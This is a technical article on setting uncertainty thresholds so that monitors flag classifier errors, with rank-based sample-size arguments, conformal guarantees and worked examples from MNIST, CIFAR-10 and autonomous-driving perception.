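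One problem is that some classes had very few errors. The table compares the smallest error distances in the two MNIST sets for six of the ten digits.

| Digit | Training errors | Smallest distance | Test errors | Smallest distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33 | 0.704 | 3 | 0.792 |
| 3 | 112 | 0.714 | 12 | 0.710 |
| 4 | 87 | 0.714 | 10 | 0.707 |
| 5 | 82 | 0.707 | 9 | 0.848 |
| 8 | 270 | 0.685 | 40 | 0.725 |
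| 9 | 105 | 0.718 | 29 | 0.697 |

The thresholds behind the 0.04% figure must come from the training errors. The correctly classified test image of a 0 that was furthest from the digit's centroid had a distance of 0.7225. That is above the smallest distance among the digit's training errors but below the smallest among its test errors, so a threshold taken from the test errors would not have flagged the image.

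Taking thresholds from the test errors would have been worse. For seven of the ten digits, the smallest distance among the training errors is below the smallest among the test errors, so a threshold taken from the test errors would have missed at least one training error. The gap is widest for 0 and 5, which had only three and nine test errors. The network classified all 1,000 test images of frogs correctly, so that class had no test errors from which to take a threshold.

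The training thresholds weren't perfect either. For each of the digits 3, 4 and 9, at least one test error was closer to the centroid than the threshold. The method therefore missed at least three of the 162 test errors, although everything below the threshold was expected to be correct.

### Why the errors looked so easy to separate

A more serious problem is that the 2024 results use the centroid of the true class. The size of the error distances has already shown this, and the counts confirm it. For the digit 0, the correct and incorrect training predictions add up to 5,923, the number of zeros in the MNIST training set.

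A short calculation shows how far this choice separates the two groups by itself. The centroids of an accurate network lie close to the corners of the space of outputs, where one class has probability 1 and all the others have 0. Suppose the true class is at such a corner, the network gives it probability a, and it gives the predicted, wrong class probability b. The prediction went to the wrong class, so b is at least as large as a. The squared distance to the true class's corner then satisfies

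d² ≥ (1 − a)² + b² ≥ (1 − a)² + a² ≥ 1/2

The last expression is smallest when a = 1/2, so any classifier's errors are at least √(1/2), or about 0.707, from the true class's corner. The real centroids lie slightly inside the corners, which lowers this limit a little. The smallest training-error distances in the study range from 0.685 to 0.725, and the lowest is for the digit 8, whose correct outputs were the most spread out.

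Unlike the errors, most correct predictions lie at a distance of 0.707 or less. If the true class has a probability a of at least 1/2, the other probabilities add up to 1 − a, so the sum of their squares is at most (1 − a)². The squared distance is therefore at most 2(1 − a)², which is no more than 1/2. A correct prediction can lie beyond 0.707 only if its confidence is below 1/2.

A network that chose digits at random, always with 99% confidence, would pass this test perfectly. Its correct outputs would lie near the true class's corner and its errors about 1.4 away. The monitor appears to work because measuring the distance to the true class requires already knowing the correct answer.

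### The same rule without the true class

By the calculation above, the distance to the predicted class's centroid exceeds 0.707 only when the confidence is below 1/2. A threshold near 0.7 therefore flags only predictions where the network gave its chosen class a probability of about 1/2 or less.

Sikar and colleagues used the predicted class in their 2025 study, so its figures show how the method would perform in use. The missed-error counts below are approximations calculated from the published ratios of correct to wrong predictions.

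| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 60,000 | 50,000 |
| Errors | 926 | about 250 |
| Images flagged at 0.7 | about 75 | 4 |
| Images flagged at 0.05 | 8.2% | 1.2% |
| Errors missed at 0.05 | about 87 (9%) | about 92 (36%) |

Even if all 75 digits flagged at 0.7 were errors, the monitor would miss 851 of the 926 errors, or 92%. A threshold of 0.05 is far more useful on MNIST. It catches about nine in ten errors and flags roughly five correct images for each error caught. On CIFAR-10, the same threshold misses more than a third of the errors. The vision transformer makes fewer errors than the small network, but a larger share of them are made with high confidence.

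Applied to distances to the predicted class, the minimum rule would set a single threshold at the smallest error distance. About 87 MNIST errors lie below 0.05, so the threshold would also be below 0.05 and would flag at least 8.2% of the images, far more than 0.04%.

The share of images sent to a person would also vary by digit. In 2024, Sikar and colleagues tried cutting each threshold to a tenth of its original value, or about 0.07. This would send a person 16% of the 8s, but less than 3% of the 0s and 1s.

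The mistake is easy to make because test data come with labels, and the scoring code can use them. A team can guard against it by deleting the label column before computing the scores and adding the labels back only to sort the results into correct and wrong.

### Rules that use only the correct predictions

A team that has few errors, or doubts that they represent future ones, can set the threshold from the correct predictions. The simplest rule accepts a fixed share of them, such as 95%. With 9,800 correct predictions, the threshold is the score that 490 of them reach or exceed. Like Weiss and Tonella's thresholds, this fixes the false alarm rate but not the miss rate.

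*Seeing the Options* (2026) studies models that choose an item on a web page and can abstain if none fits. With a fixed threshold, one measure of performance varied by 16.5 percentage points between separately trained versions of a model. When each version had its own threshold, set to give exactly 5% false abstention, the variation fell to 5.4 points. The remaining variation came from differences in how well the versions recognised cases where they should abstain, which a threshold based on false alarms can't correct.

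Another rule comes from a common way of finding outliers. Pomponi, Scardapane and Uncini (2020), in *Bayesian Neural Networks With Maximum Mean Discrepancy Regularization*, collect the scores of correctly classified samples after training and compute

t = Q3 + γ(Q3 − Q1)

Here Q1 and Q3 are the lower and upper quartiles of the correct predictions' scores, and the user chooses γ. If Q1 is 0.05 and Q3 is 0.25, then γ = 1.5 gives a threshold of 0.55, and the monitor misses one of the ten example errors. With γ = 3, the threshold is 0.85 and the monitor misses five.

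A few very uncertain correct predictions hardly affect the rule's threshold, because they hardly move the quartiles. But the false alarm rate depends on the shape of the distribution. With γ = 1.5, the monitor flags about 0.35% of the correct predictions if their scores follow a normal distribution, and about 4.8% if they follow an exponential one, which has a longer upper tail. Uncertainty scores tend to have long upper tails, since most correct predictions are confident and a few are not. There is little reason to prefer this rule to directly choosing the share of correct predictions to accept.

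### Rules that use all predictions together

Tomita, Skinner and Ho (2021), in *Bayesian Deep Learning for Segmentation for Autonomous Safe Planetary Landing*, set the threshold at the mean uncertainty of the whole validation set. Their network labels each point on an elevation map as safe or unsafe for a spacecraft to land on. They measured uncertainty as entropy from Monte Carlo dropout and kept only points below the threshold as possible landing sites.

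They also explain why the threshold must not be the mean uncertainty of the lander's current map. Unless every point has the same uncertainty, some will always be below the mean, so the system would treat those points as certain even if every prediction on the map was very doubtful. The same argument applies to any vehicle that adjusts its threshold to the current image.

A threshold set at the mean over all predictions depends very little on the errors, because there are so few of them. Suppose the 9,800 correct predictions in the running example have an average score of 0.20 and the 200 errors average 0.79. The overall mean is 0.98 × 0.20 + 0.02 × 0.79, or about 0.21. If the errors' average fell by half, the threshold would drop only to about 0.20. At 0.21, the monitor would catch all ten example errors, but it would also flag every correct prediction scoring above 0.21, which could be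 a large share of the 9,800.

Setting the threshold at a quantile of the scores for all predictions fixes the flagged rate. Yousefzadeh (2023), in *An Ambiguity Measure for Recognizing the Unknowns in Deep Learning*, suggests the 99th percentile of the training scores for teams that have neither validation data nor examples of past failures. If new images had the same spread of scores, this would flag 1% of them. In the running example, that is 100 of 10,000 images. Because 200 of the predictions are errors, the miss rate would be at least 50%, even if the score ranked every error as more uncertain than every correct prediction.

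Such a quantile needs no labels, so it is easy to update when a new version of the model has scores on a different scale. *Seeing the Options* found that a quantile threshold cut the variation in abstention between versions by 61–65% compared with a fixed value. This kind of threshold keeps the number of flags steady, but it can't show whether the flagged predictions are errors.

### Rules that use both groups

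Other rules try each candidate threshold and choose the one with the best combined result on errors and correct predictions. Many start from the ROC curve, which plots the share of errors flagged (the recall) against the false alarm rate for every threshold. Three common measures are:

- Youden's index: recall − false alarm rate. The best threshold is the point on the ROC curve furthest above the diagonal that represents guessing.
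- The geometric mean: √(recall × specificity), where specificity is the share of correct predictions accepted.
- F1: 2 × flagged errors / (all flagged inputs + all errors). This is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, the share of flagged inputs that are errors.

These measures can disagree strongly. The table compares the threshold from the running example with a hypothetical higher one.

| | Running example | Higher threshold |
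|---|---|---|
| Errors flagged | 190 of 200 | 140 of 200 |
| False alarms | 980 of 9,800 | 98 of 9,800 |
| Youden's index | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| Geometric mean | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| F1 | 0.28 | 0.64 |

The lower threshold gives a better Youden's index and geometric mean, while the higher one gives a better F1 but misses six times as many errors. When errors are rare, false alarms reduce F1 heavily. Lowering the higher threshold improves F1 only if at least 32% of the newly flagged images are errors.

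*Enhancing Decision-Making in Windows PE Malware Classification During Dataset Shifts* (2025) describes a similar problem in malware detection. Aiming for a high F1 score can lead a model to reject as few as 1% of its predictions and accept too many wrong ones. The paper instead maximises the harmonic mean of the shares of predictions correctly accepted and correctly rejected, which, like the geometric mean, is high only when both shares are high.

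Each of these measures implicitly weights missed errors against false alarms without accounting for the harm either does. With 200 errors and 9,800 correct predictions, catching one more error raises Youden's index by 1/200, and one more false alarm lowers it by 1/9,800, so one missed error counts as much as 49 false alarms. This ratio depends only on the makeup of the test set and would be the same whether the model was used on a lawnmower or an airliner.

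From up to 21 candidate thresholds, *ShiftGuard* chooses the one that accepts the most images while keeping a statistical upper bound on the error rate among accepted images below a target. If no candidate qualifies, the system accepts nothing. This rule is a better starting point for a safety argument than a combined score, although a low error rate among accepted images can result from an accurate classifier as well as a good monitor.

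### How recent driving systems choose their thresholds

Few recent driving papers derive their thresholds from misclassified validation cases by a stated rule. *Centaur* (2025), for example, uses 0.80, half the maximum entropy for five classes (0.5 × ln 5), without fitting the threshold to data. This choice is simple and easy to reproduce, but it doesn't depend on the uncertainty values of the model's errors.

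*GEMINUS* (2025) chooses its threshold by driving performance. A component called a router picks a specialised network for each traffic scene, and a general network takes over when the router is too uncertain. The paper tested thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 in a driving simulation, and 0.5 gave the best driving score. This method accounts for the consequences of errors and false alarms together, but only in the simulated scenes, and a good average score can hide a rare dangerous error.

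*Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) chooses the confidence threshold that gives the highest recall in detecting objects, including kinds the model has never seen. The best threshold was 0.80 on the validation data and 0.75 on the test data, which contained different unknown objects.

Manchingal, Amaritei and colleagues (2025) come closer to using errors in *Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles*. Their racing car classifies the bend ahead into one of seven classes, starts to slow down at an entropy of 2.2 and stops at 2.6. They don't explain how they chose these values, but they publish average entropies for different kinds of error. Hard right turns that the network read as easy left turns averaged 2.31, and those it read as medium right turns averaged 2.45, compared with 0.61 for correctly recognised straights. The 2.2 threshold is just below both error averages, so the car would slow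 down for a typical error of either kind. But the averages don't show how many errors fell below 2.2, where the car would continue at full speed.

The clearest recent case of a threshold based on validation errors is in Mandalika, V and Nambiar (2025), in *PRIMEDrive-CoT*. Their system detects objects in simulated traffic and scores each one with a weighted sum of its class entropy and the error in its estimated direction:

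U = w_1 H(p) + w_2 |θ_pred − θ_ref|

Here θ_pred is the predicted direction of the object and θ_ref is a reference direction. The threshold was set at 0.8 because this value "consistently aligned with misclassified or low-confidence predictions" in the validation set. Objects with values above the threshold go to a further stage of processing.

That description doesn't specify a rule that another team could repeat. It could mean the minimum over the errors, a low quantile or a value picked by eye from a plot, and the paper gives no miss rate or false alarm rate to narrow it down. Including low-confidence predictions also makes the check partly circular. Entropy is usually high when confidence is low, so a threshold on a score that contains entropy will tend to flag low-confidence predictions whether or not they are wrong. To show that 0.8 catches errors, Mandalika and colleagues would need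 to count the misclassified objects separately and report how many scored below it.

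## How many errors are needed to trust the threshold

Counting the test errors below a threshold shows how well the threshold works on those test errors. The system will make different errors in operation, and some may score lower than any of the errors used to set the threshold. How often that happens depends largely on how many errors were used, and a short argument about ranks gives the exact figure.

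### The rank argument

Suppose a team sets the threshold at the k-th lowest of n error scores. We assume that the errors are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information and a new error is as likely as any old one to hold any given rank. We also assume for now that no two scores are equal.

1. The model makes a new error. Add its score to the n old ones and sort all n + 1 scores from lowest to highest.
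2. Because the errors are exchangeable, the new score has the same chance, 1/(n + 1), of landing in each position.
3. The new score is below the threshold exactly when it lands in one of the positions 1 to k.
4. The probability that the monitor misses the new error is therefore k/(n + 1).

If some scores are equal, the probability can only fall, because the monitor also flags scores that equal the threshold.

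For the minimum rule, k is 1. The chance of missing the next error is 25% with three listed errors, 9.1% with ten and 5% with nineteen. Getting it down to 1% takes 99 errors.

The argument holds for any network, however the scores are spread and however good the uncertainty score is. A useless score gives the same miss rate as a good one, but many more false alarms.

The low-quantile rule needs a small correction. With 200 errors and an allowed miss rate of 5%, it sets the threshold at the eleventh-lowest score, so the next error has an 11/201, or 5.5%, chance of falling below it. Using the tenth-lowest score instead reduces that chance to 10/201, just under 5%.

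### Average and high-confidence guarantees

The 5% miss rate for nineteen errors is an average over all the sets of nineteen errors that a team might have collected. A team collects only one set and gets one threshold, and it can't observe that threshold's true miss rate. The true rate may be 1% or 15%, depending on which errors the team happened to collect.

For the minimum rule, the chance of an unlucky result is easy to work out. Choose a limit r for the miss rate, and let q be the score that a share r of all possible errors fall below. The true miss rate exceeds r only if the lowest listed error scores above q, which means that all n listed errors do. Each has a probability of 1 − r of scoring above q, so

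P(true miss rate > r) = (1 − r)^n

This step assumes that the errors are independent draws from one distribution, which is stronger than assuming exchangeability. With nineteen errors and a limit of 5%, the probability is 0.95^19, or 38%. Reducing that probability to 5% requires 59 errors, or 299 if the limit is 1%. For 95% confidence, the number of errors needed is about 3/r, where r is the limit.

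| Errors, all caught | Average miss rate | Chance that the true miss rate exceeds 5% | Upper limit on the miss rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 86% | 63% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 60% | 26% |
| 19 | 5.0% | 38% | 15% |
| 59 | 1.7% | 4.8% | 5.0% |
| 299 | 0.3% | below 0.001% | 1.0% |

The same reasoning works for higher thresholds. If the threshold is the k-th lowest score, its true miss rate exceeds r when fewer than k of the listed errors score below q. The number that do so follows a binomial distribution:

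P(true miss rate > r) = the sum, for j from 0 to k − 1, of C(n, j) · r^j · (1 − r)^(n − j)

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. The table applies this to the 200 errors in the running example, with r = 5%.

| Threshold | Listed errors missed | Average miss rate | Chance that the true miss rate exceeds 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eleventh-lowest score | 10 | 5.5% | 58% |
| Tenth-lowest | 9 | 5.0% | 45% |
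| Fifth-lowest | 4 | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| Lowest | 0 | 0.5% | 0.004% |

A threshold that misses 5% of the listed errors is therefore more likely than not to have a true miss rate above 5%. For a team to be 95% confident that the true rate is at most 5%, the threshold can miss no more than four of the 200 errors, or 2%. With 93 errors it can miss one, and with 59 it can't miss any.

### From errors to test images

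Dividing the number of errors by the model's error rate gives the number of labelled images that a team should expect to need.

| Aim | Errors needed | Images at a 2% error rate | Images at a 0.1% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate of 5% on average | 19 | 950 | 19,000 |
| Miss rate up to 5%, 95% confidence | 59 | 2,950 | 59,000 |
| Miss rate up to 1%, 95% confidence | 299 | 14,950 | 299,000 |

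These figures are averages, so a team that labels exactly 2,950 images has about an even chance of finding fewer than 59 errors. It would need to label about 3,600 to be 95% sure of finding at least 59.

Setting a threshold for a more accurate model takes more test data because the model makes fewer errors. If the classifier in the running example improved from a 2% error rate to 0.1%, the 10,000 test images would contain about ten errors instead of 200. Even with the threshold at the lowest of those ten scores, there would be a 60% chance that the true miss rate exceeded 5%.

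Requiring the same miss rate of both models overstates how many images the better one needs, because it can tolerate a higher miss rate. Suppose the aim is a remaining error rate of 0.01%, or one missed error in 10,000 inputs. The model with a 2% error rate then needs a miss rate of 0.5%, which takes 598 errors, or 29,900 images. The model with a 0.1% error rate needs a miss rate of only 10%, which takes 29 errors, or 29,000 images. The image counts are nearly the same because both are about three divided by the remaining error rate. A team comparing models should therefore fix the remaining error rate instead of the miss rate.

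Very low error rates make this kind of testing infeasible. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) calculates that testing redundant perception systems to a better-than-human standard would take 36.9 billion frames in the best case, with two systems whose errors are almost uncorrelated.

### Setting a warning threshold from unsafe cases alone

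*Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) applied the rank argument to warning systems for robots and drivers. Conformal prediction is a family of methods that use ranks in held-out data to provide guarantees about new cases.

In their set-up, a model predicts the near future, such as where other cars will be, and the system computes a safety score from the prediction, such as the distance to the nearest car. A situation is unsafe if the true distance later turns out to be below a fixed limit. Low scores indicate danger, so the directions are the reverse of those for an uncertainty score. The method has three steps:

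1. Collect the predicted safety scores of n past situations that turned out to be unsafe.
2. For a new situation, find its rank among those scores, breaking ties at random.
3. Warn the driver unless the new score is higher than roughly a share 1 − ε of the unsafe ones.

The chance of failing to warn in an unsafe situation is then at most ε + 1/(n + 1). To meet a target, the team sets ε to the target minus 1/(n + 1), which is slightly more cautious than the rank argument requires. With 19 unsafe cases and a target of 5%, ε is zero and the system always warns, although a threshold at the most extreme case would have met the target. Luo and colleagues recommend using about 1.5/target − 1 unsafe cases, which is 29 for a 5% target.

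The only statistical assumption is that each new case, taken on its own, is exchangeable with the past cases. The new cases may be related to one another, like successive moments of one drive.

The method can't make up for a shortage of errors. Luo and colleagues prove that if a warning rule uses only the ranks of the scores and guarantees a miss rate of at most ε, its false alarm rate is at least 1 − (n + 1)ε, where n is the number of errors used to set the threshold. For ten errors and a guarantee of 5%, that is 45%. A monitor could reach 5% with ten errors by applying the minimum rule to a random 55% of inputs and flagging the other 45% regardless of score. It would miss 0.55 × 1/11 of the errors, which is 5%, but at least 45% of correct predictions would become false alarms.

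The driver-warning experiment used an existing network, Trajectron++, to predict the paths of road users in two public driving datasets: nuScenes, with 952 scenes from Boston and Singapore, and Lyft, with about 16,000 scenes. Paths within a scene are related, so the experiment used one random path from each. Each of 100 random splits of the data left 50 to 70 unsafe cases in nuScenes and about 50 in Lyft for setting the threshold. The miss rate stayed within the bound, and the false alarm rate on nuScenes was well below 1%.

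The grasping experiment is closer to setting an abstention threshold because its score is a network's own predicted probability that a gripper will pick up an object. With ε at 5%, the system missed 5% of failed grasps and gave false alarms on 11% of successful ones. With ε at 10%, it missed 10% and the false alarm rate fell to 4%. The driving results were probably better because a car's present position is a good predictor of its position a few seconds later.

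Luo and colleagues also replaced the grasping score with random numbers. The miss rate stayed within the bound, but the false alarm rate rose to 90–95%. Meeting the miss-rate guarantee is therefore no evidence that a monitor is useful.

### One threshold in a whole fleet

An average guarantee may suit an individual driver better than a manufacturer. Luo and colleagues point out that most drivers will face at most one collision, so it hardly matters to them whether one failed warning makes another more likely. It matters a great deal to a company with many vehicles, because several warnings could fail at once.

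The Lyft data showed little sign of correlated failures. With ε at 6%, the miss rate had a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points across the 100 splits (a variance of 0.0014), roughly what independent failures would produce with so few unsafe cases. But the experiment could hardly have detected a correlation, because it used one path per scene and shuffled the scenes before every split. Such a test would not reveal the effect of a new kind of road sign that confused every car in a city on the same morning.

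Every vehicle in a fleet also uses the same threshold. If the listed errors happen to have unusually high scores, that threshold will be bad for the whole fleet, and a guarantee that holds only on average over possible lists doesn't protect against this. A manufacturer therefore has good reason to want the high-confidence guarantee.

Luo and colleagues greatly overestimate how many errors that guarantee requires. Their formula gives about 600 unsafe cases for a 5% limit at 95% confidence because it comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound that is loose when the rate is small. The exact binomial calculation gives 59, so high confidence requires about three times as many errors as the average guarantee, rather than thirty times.

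### The Neyman-Pearson rule

Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, turned the binomial calculation into a general rule for choosing a threshold. The Neyman-Pearson approach caps the rate of the more serious kind of mistake and makes the other kind as rare as possible. Their example of a serious mistake is telling a cancer patient that they are healthy. For an abstention threshold, the more serious mistake is accepting a wrong prediction, so the cap applies to the miss rate.

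The user chooses a limit for the miss rate and an acceptable chance of exceeding it. Their algorithm then finds the least strict rank that satisfies both, which for the running example is the fifth-lowest score. It works out the rank from n and the two chosen numbers before looking at any scores, so the search doesn't weaken the guarantee. The smallest workable n is 59 for a 5% limit at 95% confidence, 45 for a 5% limit at 90%, and 29 for a 10% limit at 95%. (The paper prints the last two the wrong way round.)

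Tong and colleagues also tested the usual practice of choosing the threshold so that the observed rate is at most 5%. They simulated 1,000 data sets, each with about 500 cases of the important class. The true rate exceeded 5% in about half of them, and cross-validation did no better.

One of their real examples, predicting state-led mass killings, has few cases, just as a good perception model has few errors. Only 60 of 6,365 observations came before an episode. The algorithm uses half of these to train the score, which leaves about 30 for setting the threshold. That is too few for a 5% limit even at 90% confidence, so they suggest a limit of 20% instead. A team with a finished perception model can use all of its errors to set the threshold, unless it needs some of them to choose or tune the score.

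### Guarantees on accepted predictions

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, bound a different quantity, the selective risk, which is the share of accepted predictions that are wrong. In the running example, this is 10 out of 8,830, or 0.11%. Their algorithm runs a binary search over thresholds and calculates an exact binomial upper limit on the selective risk at each one. Because each result determines which threshold is tried next, the algorithm divides the allowed chance of failure among the thresholds it tries.

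One test used a network with about 93.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, with roughly 5,000 images to set the threshold and another 5,000 to check it. With a target error rate of 1% among accepted images, at 99.9% confidence, the system accepted 78.6% of the test images and misclassified 0.92% of those. On ImageNet, a larger network accepted about 59% of the images with a target of 2%, counting a prediction as correct if the true class was among the network's top five.

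A monitor can have a low selective risk and still miss most of the network's errors. When Geifman and El-Yaniv set the CIFAR-10 target at 6%, the monitor accepted 97.8% of the images, and the network was wrong on 5.7% of those. The network was wrong on about 6.5% of all images, so the monitor must have missed roughly 87% of the errors. At the 1% target, it still missed about 11%.

| Method | Quantity bounded | Kind of guarantee | Data used to set the threshold |
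|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Chance of missing the next unsafe case | Average over possible data sets | Unsafe cases only |
| Tong and colleagues | True miss rate of the chosen threshold | Holds with a chosen confidence | Cases of the important class only |
| Geifman and El-Yaniv | Share of accepted predictions that are wrong | Holds with a chosen confidence | All predictions, right and wrong |

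The selective risk is arguably more relevant to a passenger, because it describes the predictions the vehicle acts on. But like the remaining error rate, it rises when the model makes more errors, even if the monitor catches the same share of them.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work on robots still calibrates on a handful of failures. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) fits a warning system for a small drone to 25 unsafe flights. The system compares each new situation with the nearest known safe and unsafe ones. Adding safe flights to the data reduced false alarms without weakening the miss-rate guarantee. The method also doesn't need to split the unsafe flights between training and setting the threshold. The standard classifiers in the comparison used 15 for training and left ten for the threshold. By the rank argument, ten flights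 can't guarantee a miss rate below 9.1%, whereas 25 could guarantee 3.8%. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) uses the same kind of score to warn test pilots, who see a number that rises with the risk and can abort the manoeuvre when it exceeds the chosen miss rate.

Object detectors need a different count because they can overlook an object entirely. Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, extend the average guarantee to detection, beginning with the confidence a detection needs before the system keeps it. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, apply that first step to road images. For each image they compute the share of labelled objects that the detector misses, including those it never found, and average this over n images to get R. They then choose the highest confidence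 threshold that satisfies

n/(n + 1) · R + 1/(n + 1) ≤ the allowed miss rate

If each image held one error that the monitor either caught or missed, the left side would be the number missed plus one, divided by n + 1, which is the rank formula again.

With an allowed miss rate of 20% and a separate threshold for each type of weather, the detector missed 18.8% to 19.4% of the objects in new images of fog, rain, snow and sand, and produced 1.6 to 6.2 false detections per image. With the same limit, it produced 43 to 117 false detections per image on night-time images from another collection. A 20% miss rate is already lenient for a car, so a valid guarantee can still be of little practical use.

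*Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) controls the miss rate of a single alarm for the whole image, which avoids counting objects. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) combines abstention with a second threshold that gives each accepted input a set of possible labels rather than one.

In *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, Zhou and Wang (2026) simulated choosing thresholds without a guarantee, requiring only that the observed selective risk on 200 labelled points be at most 5%. On new data, the error rate among accepted inputs exceeded 5% in 49% to 73% of the trials. This never happened in the trials when they used an exact binomial bound instead, but with a 5% limit the system accepted almost no inputs.

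Their calculation explains why. At 90% confidence, certifying a 5% limit with the exact bound takes 149 accepted points with no errors. That is more than 59, despite the lower confidence, because they divide the allowed chance of failure among 200 candidate thresholds. With Hoeffding's inequality, it would take 1,520. These figures count accepted predictions, which are far easier to collect than errors, so the problem is less severe for a team with 10,000 labelled images.

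How often the system abstains also depends on whether the guarantee holds on average or with high probability. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) compares methods on ImageNet, using 1,000 images to set the threshold. The method with an average guarantee was the least conservative, and the one with a high-probability guarantee was the most conservative.

### Counting errors in video

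In both k/(n + 1) and (1 − r)^n, n is the number of separate errors, not frames. The earlier example had 200 misread frames of 15 signs. If every frame of a sign had the same score, the list would hold only 15 distinct scores, and n would be 15 instead of 200. Under the minimum rule, the average miss rate would then be 1/16, or 6.3%, instead of 0.5%, and the chance of a true miss rate above 5% would be 46% instead of 0.004%.

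Real frames of a sign differ a little, so the truth lies somewhere between 15 and 200. Noonan (2026), in *The Exceedance Design Effect*, gives a formula for the effective number of observations in groups of m:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation, between two frames of the same sign, in which side of the threshold they fall on. With about 13 frames per sign, the 200 frames are equivalent to about 90 independent errors if ρ is 0.1, 28 if it is 0.5 and 15 if it is 1.

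The correlation between the scores is not a substitute for ρ. Noonan constructs a case in which the scores are uncorrelated but ρ is 0.44. The effective number also depends on where the threshold is. In one collection of text, 1,000 sentences drawn as whole documents were equivalent to about 217 independent sentences for estimating the median and about 621 for the 95th percentile. A team should therefore measure ρ at the low quantile where it intends to put the threshold.

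Noonan warns that putting the effective number into a formula for independent data doesn't produce a valid guarantee, because the formula only describes how much the result varies in large samples. The paper also gives a bound that holds however strongly the frames within a group depend on each other, but it again relies on Hoeffding's inequality, so a 5% limit at 95% confidence would require about 600 signs, each with the same number of frames.

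Choosing one misread frame at random from each sign is simpler, and 59 signs are then enough if they are independent. However, this discards most of the frames, and a different random choice can give a different threshold. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (2018) averages the results of many such choices, but this doubles the guaranteed upper limit on the failure rate. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) keeps all the observations and gives each group the same total weight, without doubling the limit. Its guarantee holds on average and depends on the number of groups, so 15 signs would still be too few to guarantee 5%.

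All these methods concern a single misread frame from a new sign. If one accepted misreading is enough to cause harm, a team should use the lowest score among each sign's misread frames. The rank argument then gives the chance that the monitor misses at least one misread frame of the next such sign. This choice lowers the threshold and causes more false alarms.

*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) also reduces each robot run to one number, the highest value of a smoothed score. It sets the threshold from successful runs only, so its guarantee covers false alarms but not missed failures.

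Even errors on separate signs may not be independent. A camera with a raindrop on its lens may misread twenty signs in one drive, and those twenty errors might provide little more information than one. When errors within a drive share a cause like this, the safest value for n is the number of drives that contain an error.

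## Why correct predictions are flagged too

The sample-size calculations use only the errors, but the monitor applies the resulting threshold to every input. Some correct predictions score as high as the errors, even when the model is confident.

Suppose the five networks in an ensemble classify an image of a stop sign, assigning the class "stop" probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.60. All five predictions are correct, and the mean confidence is 0.90. If the uncertainty score is the standard deviation of the five probabilities, it is 0.15, so a threshold of 0.10 flags the image.

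The fifth network alone causes the flag. Without it, the standard deviation would be 0.015. If the other four probabilities stay the same, the monitor flags the image whenever the fifth network's probability is below about 0.72.

The standard deviation can also be close to zero on a doubtful prediction, because it is low whenever the networks agree. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, saw both effects when they tracked the mean and spread of the probabilities from five object detectors approaching a stop sign. In one test with a real car at 10 mph, a person stood partly in front of the sign. The mean probability was above 0.75 from about 28 metres to 12 metres away, dropped to 0.15 at about 10 metres while the spread rose sharply, and recovered by 7 metres. At 25 mph, all five detectors missed the sign at the stopping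 distance of 19 metres, with almost no spread.

### What makes a correct prediction uncertain

One cause is a rare view that a person can still read at once, such as a sign that a lorry has knocked sideways. The training data may contain few such views, so separately trained networks can give quite different probabilities.

Blur, fog and darkness remove detail from the image, which tends to spread the probability over several classes even when the correct class still has the highest. In simulations by Vassilev and colleagues, the spread for one detector across test scenes was greatest in thick fog with the sun below the horizon. Probability can also spread between similar classes. A 30 sign and an 80 sign differ in one digit, so for a distant 30 sign the model may assign only slightly more probability to 30 than to 80.

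When one network disagrees with the rest, as in the stop-sign example, the cause may just be an unlucky training run. In a larger ensemble, that network has less effect on the standard deviation. If 19 networks gave about 0.97 and one gave 0.60, the standard deviation would be 0.08, and the monitor would accept the image.

*Classification with Reject Option* (2025) separates novelty from ambiguity as reasons to reject an input. It uses conformal prediction to produce a set of plausible labels. With two classes, an empty set indicates novelty and a set with both labels indicates ambiguity. The knocked-over sign is closer to novelty and the blurred one to ambiguity, but a single uncertainty score doesn't distinguish them.

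### Counting every flag

The flagged rate has one part from the errors and another from the correct predictions:

flagged rate = error rate × share of errors caught + share correct × false alarm rate

For the running example, this is

0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.10 = 0.019 + 0.098 = 0.117

The monitor flags 11.7% of the images, and 84% of those flags are false alarms. Flagged errors make up only 1.9% of the images, a figure that is easy to mistake for the total flagged rate.

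The designer of the fallback needs the flagged rate of 11.7%, because the vehicle reacts to a false alarm as it does to a flagged error. This rate determines how often the vehicle slows down, or how many people a company must employ to answer requests for help. A safety assessor also needs the number of missed errors, which the flagged rate doesn't show. A report that gives only "95% of errors caught" or only "88% of images accepted" omits a figure that one of them needs.

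*ShiftGuard* shows that a monitor can look different depending on which measure is used. With a target of at most 5% errors among accepted images, an entropy threshold accepted 84.8% of 10,000 test photographs, and only 2.05% of those were wrong. But it accepted 174 of the classifier's 708 errors, or about a quarter. It also flagged 1,518 images, of which 984 had been classified correctly. Those 984 were 10.6% of all correct predictions, a false alarm rate close to the one in the running example.

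### A stricter threshold

If the team in the running example lowers the threshold until the monitor catches 198 of the 200 errors, the monitor will also flag 2,940 correct predictions.

| | Original threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 190 of 200 | 198 of 200 |
| False alarms | 980 of 9,800 | 2,940 of 9,800 |
| Flagged rate | 11.7% | 31.4% |
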